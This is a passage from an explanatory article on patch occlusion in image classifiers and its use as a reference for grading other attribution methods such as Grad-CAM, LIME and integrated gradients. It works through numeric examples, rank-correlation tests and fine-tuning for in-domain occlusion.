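# Patch occlusion as a reference for judging other attribution methods

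## How hiding patches of an image produces an importance map

An image classifier scores a picture for every label it has learned and outputs the label with the highest score. A network that labels a photograph "Pomeranian" may do so because of the dog's face, the lawn behind it, or a toy that often lay near such dogs in the training pictures, and the score could be the same in each case. Attribution methods are procedures for finding out which parts of the image led to the output. Each produces an attribution map, a grid of numbers for how much each region contributed. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the picture.

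Nobody has an answer key for these maps. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review of the field, note that an expert who wanted to draw up the correct map would first have to understand how the network decides, which is the very thing the map was for. And the methods do not agree among themselves. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Rank correlation here means Spearman's coefficient, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how similarly two maps order the same regions.)

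Patch occlusion is one of the simplest attribution methods. It covers one region of the image, runs the model again, records how far the score fell, and then moves on to the next region. The occlusion map shows the drop for each region. Because these drops are measured directly from the model's outputs, researchers often score other attribution methods against the map.

### The other methods in brief

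*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works inside a convolutional network, which processes a picture through successive layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of activations. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, which measures how much the score would change if the activations changed slightly. It averages the gradient over the grid to get one weight per feature map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets every negative sum to zero. For the classifier VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of values.

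Integrated gradients starts from a reference image, often a blank one, and moves in small steps to the real image. It averages the gradient at each pixel along the way and multiplies that average by how much the pixel changed. LIME makes many altered copies of the image, collects the model's scores for them and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the importances. SHAP approximates each patch's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the patch's average effect on the score over all orders in which one could reveal the patches to the model. RISE covers the image with many random masks. The software note *Captum RISE API Design* describes how the program weights each mask by the model's score for the masked image, adds the weighted masks and divides by their number.

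Attention maps come from transformers, networks that cut the picture into patches and compute, in each layer, weights for how much each part of the input draws on every other part. There are many such weights, so anyone making a map has to choose which to use. In *Attention Without Grounding*, a study of models that answer questions about chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) averaged the weights from the last piece of text to each of 256 image patches over layers 10 to 20. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers together to trace the last layer's attention back to the original patches.

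Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and attention maps need access to the model's internals. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and the general form of SHAP need only its scores. Occlusion goes through a fixed list of patches, while the other three usually draw their masks at random.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the intact image and record its score for the chosen output, for example the label "Pomeranian".
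2. Replace the pixels of one patch with a fill, such as grey, and leave the rest of the image alone.
3. Run the model on this altered image and record its score for the same output.
4. Subtract the second score from the first and write the difference into the map at the place of the patch.
5. Put the patch back, go to the next one, and continue until every patch has had its turn.

In symbols, with f for the model's score and x for the image:

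score drop of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p filled)

Samek and colleagues write the same drop as f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m)), where m is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. This fills the patch with zeros. For any other fill, one adds the fill image multiplied by m to x ⊙ (1 − m).

Take an image that consists of just four patches, A to D, and a model that gives the correct label a logit of 5.0 on the intact picture. (A logit is the model's raw score for a class, before a final step turns all the scores into probabilities.) Hiding each patch in turn gives these results:

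| Hidden patch | Logit | Score drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | |
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 5.0 | 0 |
| D | 5.4 | -0.4 |

The last column is the occlusion map. Patch A matters most to this score, B matters somewhat, and hiding C makes no difference. Hiding D raises the score.

A negative drop means that the model scores the label higher without the patch than with it. This suggests that the patch held evidence against the label. If the label is "cat" and D shows part of a dog, covering D may well raise the "cat" score. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly suggest that negative regions in their own occlusion maps might indicate other, confusing classes in the picture. Alternatively, the fill itself may have raised the score.

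The four drops add up to 2.1, and nothing in the procedure would make them add up to 5.0, the score of the intact image. Integrated gradients attributions and Shapley values, by contrast, sum to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the reference. Each drop in an occlusion map comes from a separate experiment that starts from the complete picture, so the drop of 2.0 for A measures the effect of hiding A alone.

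### What Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square

The usual reference for the technique is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus had trained an eight-layer convolutional network on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. They wanted to know whether such a classifier locates the object in the picture or relies on the surroundings, since a network could learn to recognise boats by the water. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at each position.

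One of the three test images shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" falls sharply when the occluding square covers the dog's face, and the network predicts "tennis ball" if the ball is still visible. For most other positions of the square, "Pomeranian" remains the top label. In the second image, which shows a car, the classifier is most sensitive to the wheel. The third image contains several objects, including people and a dog, and the score for the correct class depends on the dog.

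Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the model localises the objects. That seems right for these three pictures, since a network that relied only on the background would have kept its answer with the dog's face hidden. Three pictures cannot show how often the same holds across ImageNet. The procedure would be just as informative about a network that relied on the water, because the score would then drop when the patch covered the area around the boat.

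From the start, they also used the square to check another visualisation method. Their paper is mainly about the deconvolutional network, which runs the layers of a trained network backwards to produce a picture of the pattern that excites a given feature map. To check these pictures, they recorded how strongly one feature map in the top convolutional layer responded as the square moved around the image. The response dropped when the square covered the structure shown in the picture, and they took this as validation.

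In the car example, the strongest feature map in that layer responds to the text on the car, while the output depends most on the wheel. An occlusion map therefore depends on the quantity recorded. The occlusion map for one feature map inside the network can differ from the one for the final label, even with the same picture and grey square.

### Patch size, stride and overlap

Occlusion requires choosing a patch size. A small patch can localise finely but may hide too little of an object to change the score, while a large one changes the score without showing which part of the hidden area was responsible. Selvaraju and colleagues tried square masks with sides of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on a picture of a cat and a dog, and judged 35 a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the standard input for VGG-16, a 10-pixel mask covers 0.2%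 of the picture, a 35-pixel mask 2.4% and a 90-pixel mask 16%. They judged the maps by appearance, which is fair for an illustration but gives no particular reason to think that 35 pixels suits another model, or an object much smaller than a cat.

The default window size also differs between software packages. It is 50 by 50 pixels in xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow*, 3 by 3 in the DEEL-AI project's documentation, and 16 in MONAI, a library for medical imaging. A window of 2,500 pixels and a window of nine hardly measure the same thing, so a reader learns little from "we ran occlusion with default settings" without the name of the package.

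Sometimes the patch size can be chosen to match the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan's main model, MedGemma, represents an X-ray as a 16 by 16 grid of patches. They hid these same patches, so their occlusion map has the same cells as the attention map. They acknowledge that signs of disease smaller than a patch may be partly lost at this resolution.

The stride is the distance the window moves between positions. If it equals the width of the window, every pixel belongs to exactly one patch, as in the example with A to D. If it is smaller, the windows overlap, and a pixel can be hidden several times, with a different drop each time. Samek and colleagues used windows of 32 by 32 pixels with a stride of 16. On a 224 by 224 image, that gives 13 positions in each direction, or 169 in all, and a pixel away from the edges lies under four windows.

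Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, gives each pixel the average drop of all the windows that cover it. If four windows cover a pixel and produce drops of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, the pixel gets 1.0. Selvaraju and colleagues instead stored each drop at the centre of its window. The same drops can therefore produce different maps. Suppose that the score depends on a single dot in the image and that the window moves one pixel at a time. Storing drops at the centre produces a flat square as wide as the window. Averaging produces a blob almost twice as wide that fades outwards, because the farther a pixel is from the dot, the fewer of its windows also cover the dot.

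The placement of the windows can also affect the map. Captum starts in one corner and continues until it has covered the whole image, so the last window in a row may extend past the edge and hide a smaller area than the others, which by itself tends to make the drop smaller. The xaitk-saliency documentation warns that coverage becomes uneven when the stride does not divide the window size. With its default window of 50 and stride of 20, some pixels along each axis lie under three windows and others under two. Averaging the drops corrects for the unequal counts, but just adding them would produce a faint grid unrelated to the image.

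### The fill

Hiding a patch means replacing its pixels with other values, which many papers call the baseline. Zeiler and Fergus used grey. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, set all three colour channels to 128, the middle of their range. Other common choices are black, random noise, a blurred copy of the same image, and the average colour of the data.

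Describing a patch's fill as "zero" is ambiguous, because most classifiers receive images after a normalising step that subtracts the average colour of the training pictures. Zeros inserted after this step stand for that average, a dull greyish tone, while zeros inserted before it are black. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) specifies zeros after normalisation, and it would help if every paper stated when the zeros are inserted.

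A plain square also adds four straight edges and a flat surface to the image, which can themselves change the score. Some researchers therefore use a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content that matches the surroundings.

### Logit, probability or margin

The score f(x) can be any number that the model produces. Hesse and colleagues use the logit of the target class. Mokuwe and colleagues use the class probability. MathWorks likewise tells users of MATLAB's occlusion function to pick a channel of the softmax layer, which turns logits into probabilities. Sadanandan and Behzadan use questions with two possible answers, such as whether a finding is present or absent, and their score is the answer margin, the lead of the model's answer over the alternative.

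The choice between logits and probabilities can alter the map. Suppose the model in the four-patch example has one rival class, whose logit stays at 1.0 whichever patch is hidden. The probability of the correct label is then 0.982 on the intact image, 0.881 without A and 0.971 without B. In logits, the drop for A was four times that for B (2.0 against 0.5). In probabilities, it is about nine times as large (0.101 against 0.011), because the same change in logit changes the probability less when the probability is close to 1. The order of the patches stays the same.

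Now suppose instead that B is the patch that tells the two classes apart, and that hiding it raises the rival's logit from 1.0 to 4.0. The margin falls from 4.0 on the intact image to 2.0 without A and 0.5 without B, a drop of 2.0 for A and 3.5 for B. B is now the most important patch by margin, but A still is by logit. The rankings differ because the logit measures support for the label alone, while the margin measures how far the label is ahead of its rival. Both matter in Zeiler and Fergus's Pomeranian example, where covering the dog's face lowers the score for "Pomeranian" and leaves "tennis ball" in the lead.

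### Signed and absolute drops

An importance map can use either the signed drops or their absolute values. Signed drops show which regions support the answer, and they rank the four patches A, B, C, D. Absolute values show which regions affect the answer in either direction, and they rank the patches A, B, D, C, because hiding D raised the score by 0.4 and hiding C did not change it.

This matters most when someone compares the occlusion map with another kind of map. Grad-CAM sets its negative values to zero, and attention weights are never negative, so neither can mark D as evidence *against* the label. Whether a high attention weight on D counts as a success or an error then depends on which version of the occlusion map it is compared with. Sadanandan and Behzadan report signed drops in their main comparison of models and absolute drops where they compare several attribution methods.

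### What it costs

Each window position takes one run of the model (a forward pass), and the intact image takes one more, so a 16 by 16 grid needs 257 passes. Halving the stride in both directions roughly quadruples the number of positions, and using a separate position for every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would take 50,176 occluded passes for a single map. Mokuwe and colleagues call the per-pixel version typically infeasible for larger images. They propose using a statistical procedure to choose the window's position and size, and they found that 200 well-chosen positions were usually enough. Sadanandan and Behzadan cut the grid for one of their models, Qwen3-VL, to 8 by 8 to save memory, which leaves 64 patches of four times the area.

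Samek and colleagues timed occlusion against two other methods on a graphics processor. For VGG-16, occlusion produced 2.4 maps per second, integrated gradients 5.8, and layer-wise relevance propagation 204. The last method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. For ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, the figures were 4.0, 8.7 and 189, in the same order. Grad-CAM also takes little compute, since it needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Because occlusion is slower, a researcher might use it to check a faster method on a sample of images and then rely on the faster method for the rest.

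Although occlusion takes a lot of computation, it requires very little of the model. It works on models without usable gradients and on models that a company offers only through an online service. It also gives the same map on every run with the same model, image and settings, unless the fill is random noise. However, the map depends heavily on the settings. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and for occlusion the assumptions are the choices described above. Two researchers using the same model and photograph can get different maps if one uses black squares and probabilities and the other uses grey squares and logits.

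### Two tests that hide patches

Researchers also hide patches in order to grade maps that other methods have produced. There are two standard ways of doing this.

The *single-deletion test* hides patches one at a time, as above, and compares the score drops with the other method's values for the same patches. In their version, Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution map's values within each patch, compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the drops in the logit, and average the result over all images. With n patches and no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a patch's two ranks.

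Suppose a method gives the four patches the values A 0.4, B 0.1, C 0.3 and D 0.2. This ranks them A, C, D, B, while the signed drops rank them A, B, C, D. The rank differences are 0 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D, so their squares add up to 6 and the coefficient is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The absolute drops rank the patches A, B, D, C, so the squares add up to 8 and the coefficient is 0.2. Both coefficients depend only on the order of the patches, so it makes no difference that A's drop is four times B's.

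The *incremental-deletion test* removes patches cumulatively, in the order given by the attribution map, and tracks how the model's score falls. The test goes back to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which extended an earlier test for black-and-white images. Other papers call it pixel flipping or region perturbation. A good map ranks the regions the model depends on first, so deleting patches in that order should make the score fall sharply early on. The test grades the map by this score curve and does not use an occlusion map.

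Samek, Binder and colleagues divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the first 100 of them, 15.7% of the image, with random values. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the score, and they repeated each run ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They summarized the results with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average of f(x) − f(x after k removals) for k from 0 to L, the total number of removals, averaged again over all images. The AOPC is larger when the score falls earlier.

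Testing deletion sequences on the four-patch image requires new measurements, because the table of single drops does not include the score with A and B both missing. Suppose that deleting patches in the order A, B, C, D takes the logit from 5.0 to 3.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.2. The falls from the starting score are 0, 2.0, 3.4, 3.8 and 4.8, and their average, the AOPC, is 2.8. Suppose the other method's order, A, C, D, B, gives 3.0, 2.8, 2.9 and 0.2. The logit stays near 3 until B is removed last, so the AOPC is only about 2.2. The first order scores higher, as it did in the single-deletion test. But the two tests need not always favour the same map, because removing two patches together can lower the score by more than the sum of their separate drops. Here, removing B alone lowered the logit by only 0.5, while removing it after A lowers the logit by 1.4.

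## The case for judging other methods against occlusion

The single-deletion test treats the occlusion map as a reference explanation, meaning an attribution map that other maps should match. Occlusion is only one attribution method among many, so using it as the reference requires a reason. The main reason is that an occlusion map consists of measurements. If the map shows 2.0 for patch A, then hiding A lowered the score by 2.0, and a reader can check this by hiding A again.

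### Intervening on the input

Many other maps contain numbers that nobody can check this way. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared occlusion with four methods that send a signal backwards through the network, including integrated gradients. They point out that occlusion directly estimates the effect of removing a feature, while the results of the backward methods are hard to relate to a change in the output. If integrated gradients gives a pixel a value of 0.3, that is the pixel's share of a total that the method divides up by a rule. Blanking the pixel won't necessarily lower the score by 0.3.

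Measurements also guard against preferring whichever map looks right. What matters here is faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the model uses, regardless of what a person would expect it to use. Ancona and colleagues give an example with a small network that reads handwritten digits. For a picture of a zero, integrated gradients put high values on the empty space in the middle, which seems sensible because the hole is what makes it a zero. The occlusion map had no such area and looked more scattered, so someone judging by eye would have picked integrated gradients. That choice would have been wrong for about the first 20 pixels. When the researchers deleted pixels in the order each map gave, the score at first changed faster with occlusion's order, and only later had integrated gradients found more of the relevant pixels. Their explanation is that the central pixels matter as a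 group, though hardly at all one by one.

Unlike the backward methods, occlusion needs no theory of how the network works inside. The version of layer-wise relevance propagation that Ancona and colleagues tested did not give meaningful maps when the network used certain smooth activation functions. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, failed in networks whose units multiply each other's outputs. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, works only on convolutional networks that average their last feature maps just before the output. The formula for occlusion's score drop does not involve layers, gradients or activation functions, so the same test runs on an old convolutional network and on a new transformer.

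This independence is valuable in a reference. If researchers used integrated gradients as the standard instead, DeepLIFT would do well because it approximates the same average gradients in a single step. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two on most of their tasks. But the high score would be little evidence that either method describes the model correctly. Occlusion has much less in common with the methods usually judged against it.

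### No sampling error

LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP (the general form of SHAP) also use only the model's scores, so they share most of the advantages above. But they usually draw their masks at random, so a second run produces a somewhat different map.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured this variation for LIME. Their model was a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into 16 categories. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same page with the same settings, so that only the random masks differed, and computed the rank correlation between the resulting maps. The answer depended heavily on how they divided the page into regions:

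| Regions used by LIME | Mean rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift (irregular areas of similar colour) | 0.432 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 |
| SLIC (compact areas of similar colour) | 0.792 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 |

Quickshift and SLIC are standard choices for LIME on images. The two most stable versions have few regions. With more regions, LIME has more coefficients to estimate, so the same number of masks gives a less precise estimate of each. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of masks from 100 to 8,000 and found that the maps became more consistent with more masks.

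A reference that varies this much would distort any comparison. If two runs correlate at 0.432, a map that exactly matched LIME's long-run average would still correlate at only about 0.66 with a single run. That figure is the square root of 0.432, from a standard result for noisy measurements that holds approximately for ranks. A reader could easily mistake the shortfall for a fault in the method being tested.

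Earlier work found the same instability in other settings. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from tabular medical records, using 1,000 artificial samples per run and selecting the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. *SAM* (2020) reports that LIME's maps of photographs often change with the random seed. Larger samples reduce the problem, but *BayLIME* (2020) notes that each extra sample requires another query to the model, and these queries take up most of the running time.

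These figures don't apply to KernelSHAP or RISE, which combine the scores differently, but both have sampling error for the same reason. For the four-patch image, KernelSHAP could avoid sampling by trying all 16 combinations of visible and hidden patches. A 16 by 16 grid has 256 patches and therefore 2^256 combinations, so KernelSHAP has to sample them. RISE averages over random masks, and halving the error of that average takes four times as many masks. Occlusion computes all its scores for the same grid in 257 runs. Without added assumptions about its coefficients, LIME would need at least 257 masks to determine the 256 coefficients and the constant term, and more to average out noise.

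All of this shows that occlusion is repeatable under fixed settings, but not that it is correct. A program that always named the top left patch as the most important would be just as repeatable. So would LIME with a fixed random seed, although the seed only selects one of the many maps that LIME might have produced. Ancona and colleagues show occlusion maps of a photograph for grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares produce maps that concentrate on the main subject. Each of these maps is repeatable, so repeatability can't help us choose between them.

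Occlusion is also precise partly because it measures something simpler than KernelSHAP does. Sarpong and Commey describe the score drop as a single term of the Shapley value, the one in which every other patch is visible. KernelSHAP's maps are noisier because it estimates an average over all the terms. A researcher who wants that average gains nothing by switching to occlusion, which gives an exact value for only one term.

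### Running the comparison

Written out in full, the single-deletion test takes six steps:

1. Choose one output and one score for both maps, for example the logit for "Pomeranian".
2. Make the occlusion map.
3. Make the other method's map for the same image, enlarge it to the size of the image if it is coarser, and add up its values within each patch.
4. Rank the patches by score drop, and rank them again by the sums from step 3.
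5. Compute the rank correlation between the two rankings.
6. Repeat this for many images and average the coefficients.

In step 1, both maps must be computed from the same score. If Grad-CAM starts from the logit and the occlusion map from the probability, some of their disagreement will come from that difference. Step 3 gives the two maps the same cells. Summing the values in each patch is the natural choice because occlusion hides all of a patch's pixels together, but positive and negative values can then cancel out. The ranking in step 4 makes it possible to compare a drop in logits with a value that isn't measured in logits. The mean in step 6 doesn't show how much the images differ. A mean of 0.25 could come from images that are all near 0.25, or from a mixture of images at 0.5 and images at zero.

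Take the four-patch image again, and suppose that another method's sums are 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0.

| Patch | Other method | Rank | Signed drop | Rank | Absolute drop | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0.0 | 4 | −0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 |

With signed drops, the two rankings differ by one place for B and for C, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With absolute drops, the rankings differ by one place for B, two for C and one for D, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation falls to 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The other method's map is the same in both cases, so a coefficient means little unless the paper states which version of the drops it used.

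Even a rank correlation of 0.8 would be weak evidence from four patches. Four patches have 24 possible orders, and four of those correlate at 0.8 or more with any given ranking, so a random map would reach 0.8 one time in six. With 256 unrelated patches, a random map's correlation would typically be within about 0.06 of zero. The spread can be wider in real images, because neighbouring patches tend to be similar.

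Sadanandan and Behzadan compared attention maps with occlusion in much the same way in their audit of chest X-ray models. Hesse and colleagues used the same procedure for their in-domain single-deletion score, but first trained the model on images with missing patches.

### Grad-CAM as the test case

The best-known use of occlusion as a reference is in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show that their maps were faithful as well as easy to read. They asked only for local faithfulness, meaning that a map should describe the model's behaviour near the image being explained. They wrote that this required a "reference explanation with high local-faithfulness", and they called occlusion an obvious choice.

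"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" compares five methods with occlusion maps for 2,510 images from the validation set of PASCAL VOC 2007, which contains photographs of everyday objects. The methods are Grad-CAM, CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and c-MWP. Guided Backpropagation sends gradients back to the pixels, discarding negative ones on the way, and shows fine detail such as a cat's stripes. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this detailed map by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. c-MWP traces the output back through the network, with units competing for a share of the probability.

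| Method | Mean rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's maps are "more faithful to the original model compared to all existing methods", but the figures support a weaker claim.

The clearest result is the rise from 0.168 to 0.261 when Guided Backpropagation is combined with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation produces almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog" when both animals are in the picture, while the occlusion map for "cat" shows only changes in the "cat" score. Multiplying by Grad-CAM's map, which does distinguish the classes, should therefore bring the result closer to occlusion. The rise is probably too large to be chance, given the number of images. The main text reports no intervals, but if the coefficients of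 single images had a standard deviation of 0.3, each mean would have a standard error of about 0.006. Grad-CAM's lead of 0.034 over c-MWP would then be several times the likely error, but the gap of 0.007 between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM could easily be noise.

"All existing methods" is too broad, however, because the table includes only three other methods. It omits layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, and LIME, although Selvaraju and colleagues take the idea of local faithfulness from the LIME paper. The figure for CAM is also problematic, because CAM cannot run on an ordinary VGG-16 unless the user alters and retrains the network. In Selvaraju and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the altered network mislabelled 33.4% of images, compared with 30.4% for the original. If the occlusion comparison also used an altered network, then 0.208 and 0.254 come from different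 methods on different models, and the difference in models may explain part of the gap.

The correlations are also low. If every image had a coefficient of 0.261, the ranking by Guided Grad-CAM would account for about 7% of the variance in the ranking by occlusion. Yet Selvaraju and colleagues describe the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps as very similar for the paper's opening picture of a cat and a dog. Both could be true, because much of a typical photograph is background, where the drops are close to zero and their order is nearly arbitrary. Two maps may agree that the cat matters most and still have a low rank correlation, since each background patch counts as much as each patch on the cat and there are many more of them.

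In a shorter paper on the same work, Selvaraju and colleagues say the score of 0.261 shows that Guided Grad-CAM "accurately reflects the behavior of the model". That is a claim about the method alone, and scoring higher than Guided Backpropagation (about 0.17) isn't enough to support it, because the better of two scores can still be low.

Both claims assume that occlusion is locally faithful, which the paper does not test. A grey square changes hundreds or thousands of pixels at once, some of them a great deal. Ancona and colleagues reserve "local" for methods that describe tiny changes to the image, and class occlusion as a *global* method because it compares a feature's presence with its absence. Selvaraju and colleagues use "local" more loosely, for any explanation of a single prediction, which covers occlusion but also all the methods in their table.

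### Methods that estimate the score drop

The premise is much easier to accept if the other method is meant to estimate the score drop. *Input times gradient* is such a method. It multiplies the gradient of the score at each pixel by the pixel's value, and one can derive this product from the definition of the score drop.

Let x be the image, b the fill, and x′ the image with patch p filled. When the pixels change only slightly, calculus gives the new score from the gradient (this is the first-order Taylor approximation):

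f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The sum runs over all pixels i. Outside the patch nothing has changed, so those terms are zero. Inside the patch x′ᵢ equals bᵢ. Moving the terms around leaves the score drop on the left:

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, summed over the pixels in p

If the fill is zero, the right side is input times gradient, summed over the patch, so step 3 of the comparison also follows from the mathematics. If the fill is some other colour, the correct estimate uses each pixel's difference from that colour in place of the input, so comparing plain input times gradient with grey-square occlusion introduces a mismatch.

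For a linear model, the gradient estimate exactly equals the score drop from occlusion. The model's score is f(x) = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where c and the weights wᵢ are fixed, so the gradient at pixel i is wᵢ for every input. Replacing each pixel xᵢ in a patch with the value bᵢ lowers the score by the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) over the patch, and the estimate is the same sum. One backward pass therefore gives the score drop for every patch.

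Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show why the gradient must be multiplied by the input. A person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second. But the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so removing the first would reduce the final capital by $105,000, and removing the second would reduce it by $10,000. Input times gradient gives these two amounts, while the gradient alone ranks the investments in the opposite order. A plain gradient map that disagreed with occlusion here would not be wrong, because it describes the effect of small changes.

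Real networks are not linear, so input times gradient can be a very poor estimate of how much the score drops when a pixel is blanked. Suppose the score rises by 2 as a pixel goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat beyond that. If the pixel's value is 3, the gradient there is zero, so input times gradient is also zero. But blanking the pixel lowers the score by 2. Input times gradient is wrong here because it is meant to estimate that drop.

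The failure comes from looking at the gradient in only one place. Ancona and colleagues show that the drop from setting a single pixel to zero is exactly the pixel's value times its *average* gradient as it alone moves from zero to that value. In the example the average is 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 = 2. Integrated gradients also averages the gradient, but along a path where all the pixels change together, so it can give a different answer even when computed correctly. Ancona and colleagues also prove that occlusion and the four backward methods can each predict the effect of removing every set of features only if the model behaves linearly, and then all five give the same map.

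Their experiments include a model close to this, a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and treated each word almost independently. On that network, the five methods were equivalent in practice. On one small digit-reading network, input times gradient came closer to occlusion than the other backward methods did. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the backward methods were poor at predicting even whether a feature raised or lowered the score. A researcher could use occlusion to check which of these cases a given model resembles before trusting the faster estimate.

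Researchers who study the components inside a network have the same two options. *Activation patching* replaces one component's activation with its value on a different input and measures the change in the output. *Attribution patching* estimates that change by multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation, which is the formula above with activations in place of pixels. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the leading term of the estimate's error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which is zero for a linear model. Across 14 pairings of a language model with a task, the average error for the five most important components ran from 7% to 69% of the range of measured effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested two models that control robots.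 The rank correlation between estimate and measurement was 0.972 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 for π0.5. Direct measurements were needed to find that the estimate worked well for one model and poorly for the other.

Two methods with different aims can correlate poorly without contradicting each other. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining models that grade chatbot answers, compares activation patching with a method that measures how much each component adds to the final score. For one model, the mean rank correlation between the two methods was −0.027. On one example from another model, the last layers added the most to the score, while patching had its largest effects in the earliest layers. This can happen because an early layer can add little to the score directly but be indispensable to everything that follows.

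Grad-CAM lies between these cases. Multiplying the activations in one cell of the last convolutional layer by that cell's own gradients would estimate the effect of blanking it. Grad-CAM instead uses gradients averaged over the whole grid and then removes negative results. Blanking a cell in that layer also differs from putting a grey square on the photograph. Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 with occlusion does not show whether the two disagree because of errors in Grad-CAM, these differences in what they compute, or both.

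Some researchers avoid choosing a reference. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (ESANN, April 2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues combined the rankings of ten attribution methods to find the 20 most influential patches of an image. They treated the correct ranking as unobserved and gave occlusion, one of the ten methods, no special status. But they still had to judge the combined rankings, which they did by masking each ranking's top patches together and measuring how much worse the classifier became.

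## The case for correcting occlusion before using it as a reference

Covering patch A with grey removes whatever A showed, but it also puts a flat square into an otherwise normal photograph, and both changes can contribute to the score drop. For most classifiers, the square makes the picture an *out-of-distribution image*, one so unlike the training images that the output may change for that reason alone. If the logit falls by 2.0, perhaps 1.2 comes from the missing dog and 0.8 from the square.

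If the square itself added 0.8 to every drop, it would not change the ranking of the patches. But the ranking can be wrong if the square disturbs the model more in some places than in others. In the four-patch example, B has a drop of 0.5 and C a drop of 0. If the whole 0.5 came from the edges of the square, B would matter as little as C, and a method that ranked C above B would be wrongly marked down.

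Hesse and colleagues therefore keep the single-deletion test but first fine-tune the model on images with hidden patches. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and either hide the patches more carefully or adjust the scores afterwards.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues start with a network already trained on ImageNet and train it for another 30 epochs (passes through the training images). They divide each image into 16 patches, which are 56 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image. In each pass, an image has a 50% chance of having one random patch set to zero after normalisation. The other images stay whole so that the network keeps training on intact images too. The learning rate is low, 0.001 for most models, and falls to a tenth of its value every ten epochs. For a ResNet-50, this training takes about seven hours on their hardware.

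Half of the training images have a patch occluded so that training matches the test. Of every 32 training images, on average 16 are intact and each of the 16 patches is missing from one. The test compares the intact image with each of its 16 occluded versions, so the intact image is used 16 times and each occluded version once, which gives the same 16 to 1 ratio. On this basis, Hesse and colleagues say that training and test conditions match exactly. They also assume that ImageNet's own training and evaluation images match, which they admit is disputable.

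After the fine-tuning, they run the single-deletion test on ImageNet's full evaluation set. The *in-domain single-deletion score* (IDSDS) is

IDSDS = (1/N) Σₙ r( ⟨A(xₙ)ₚ⟩, ⟨f(xₙ) − f(xₙ with p filled)⟩ )

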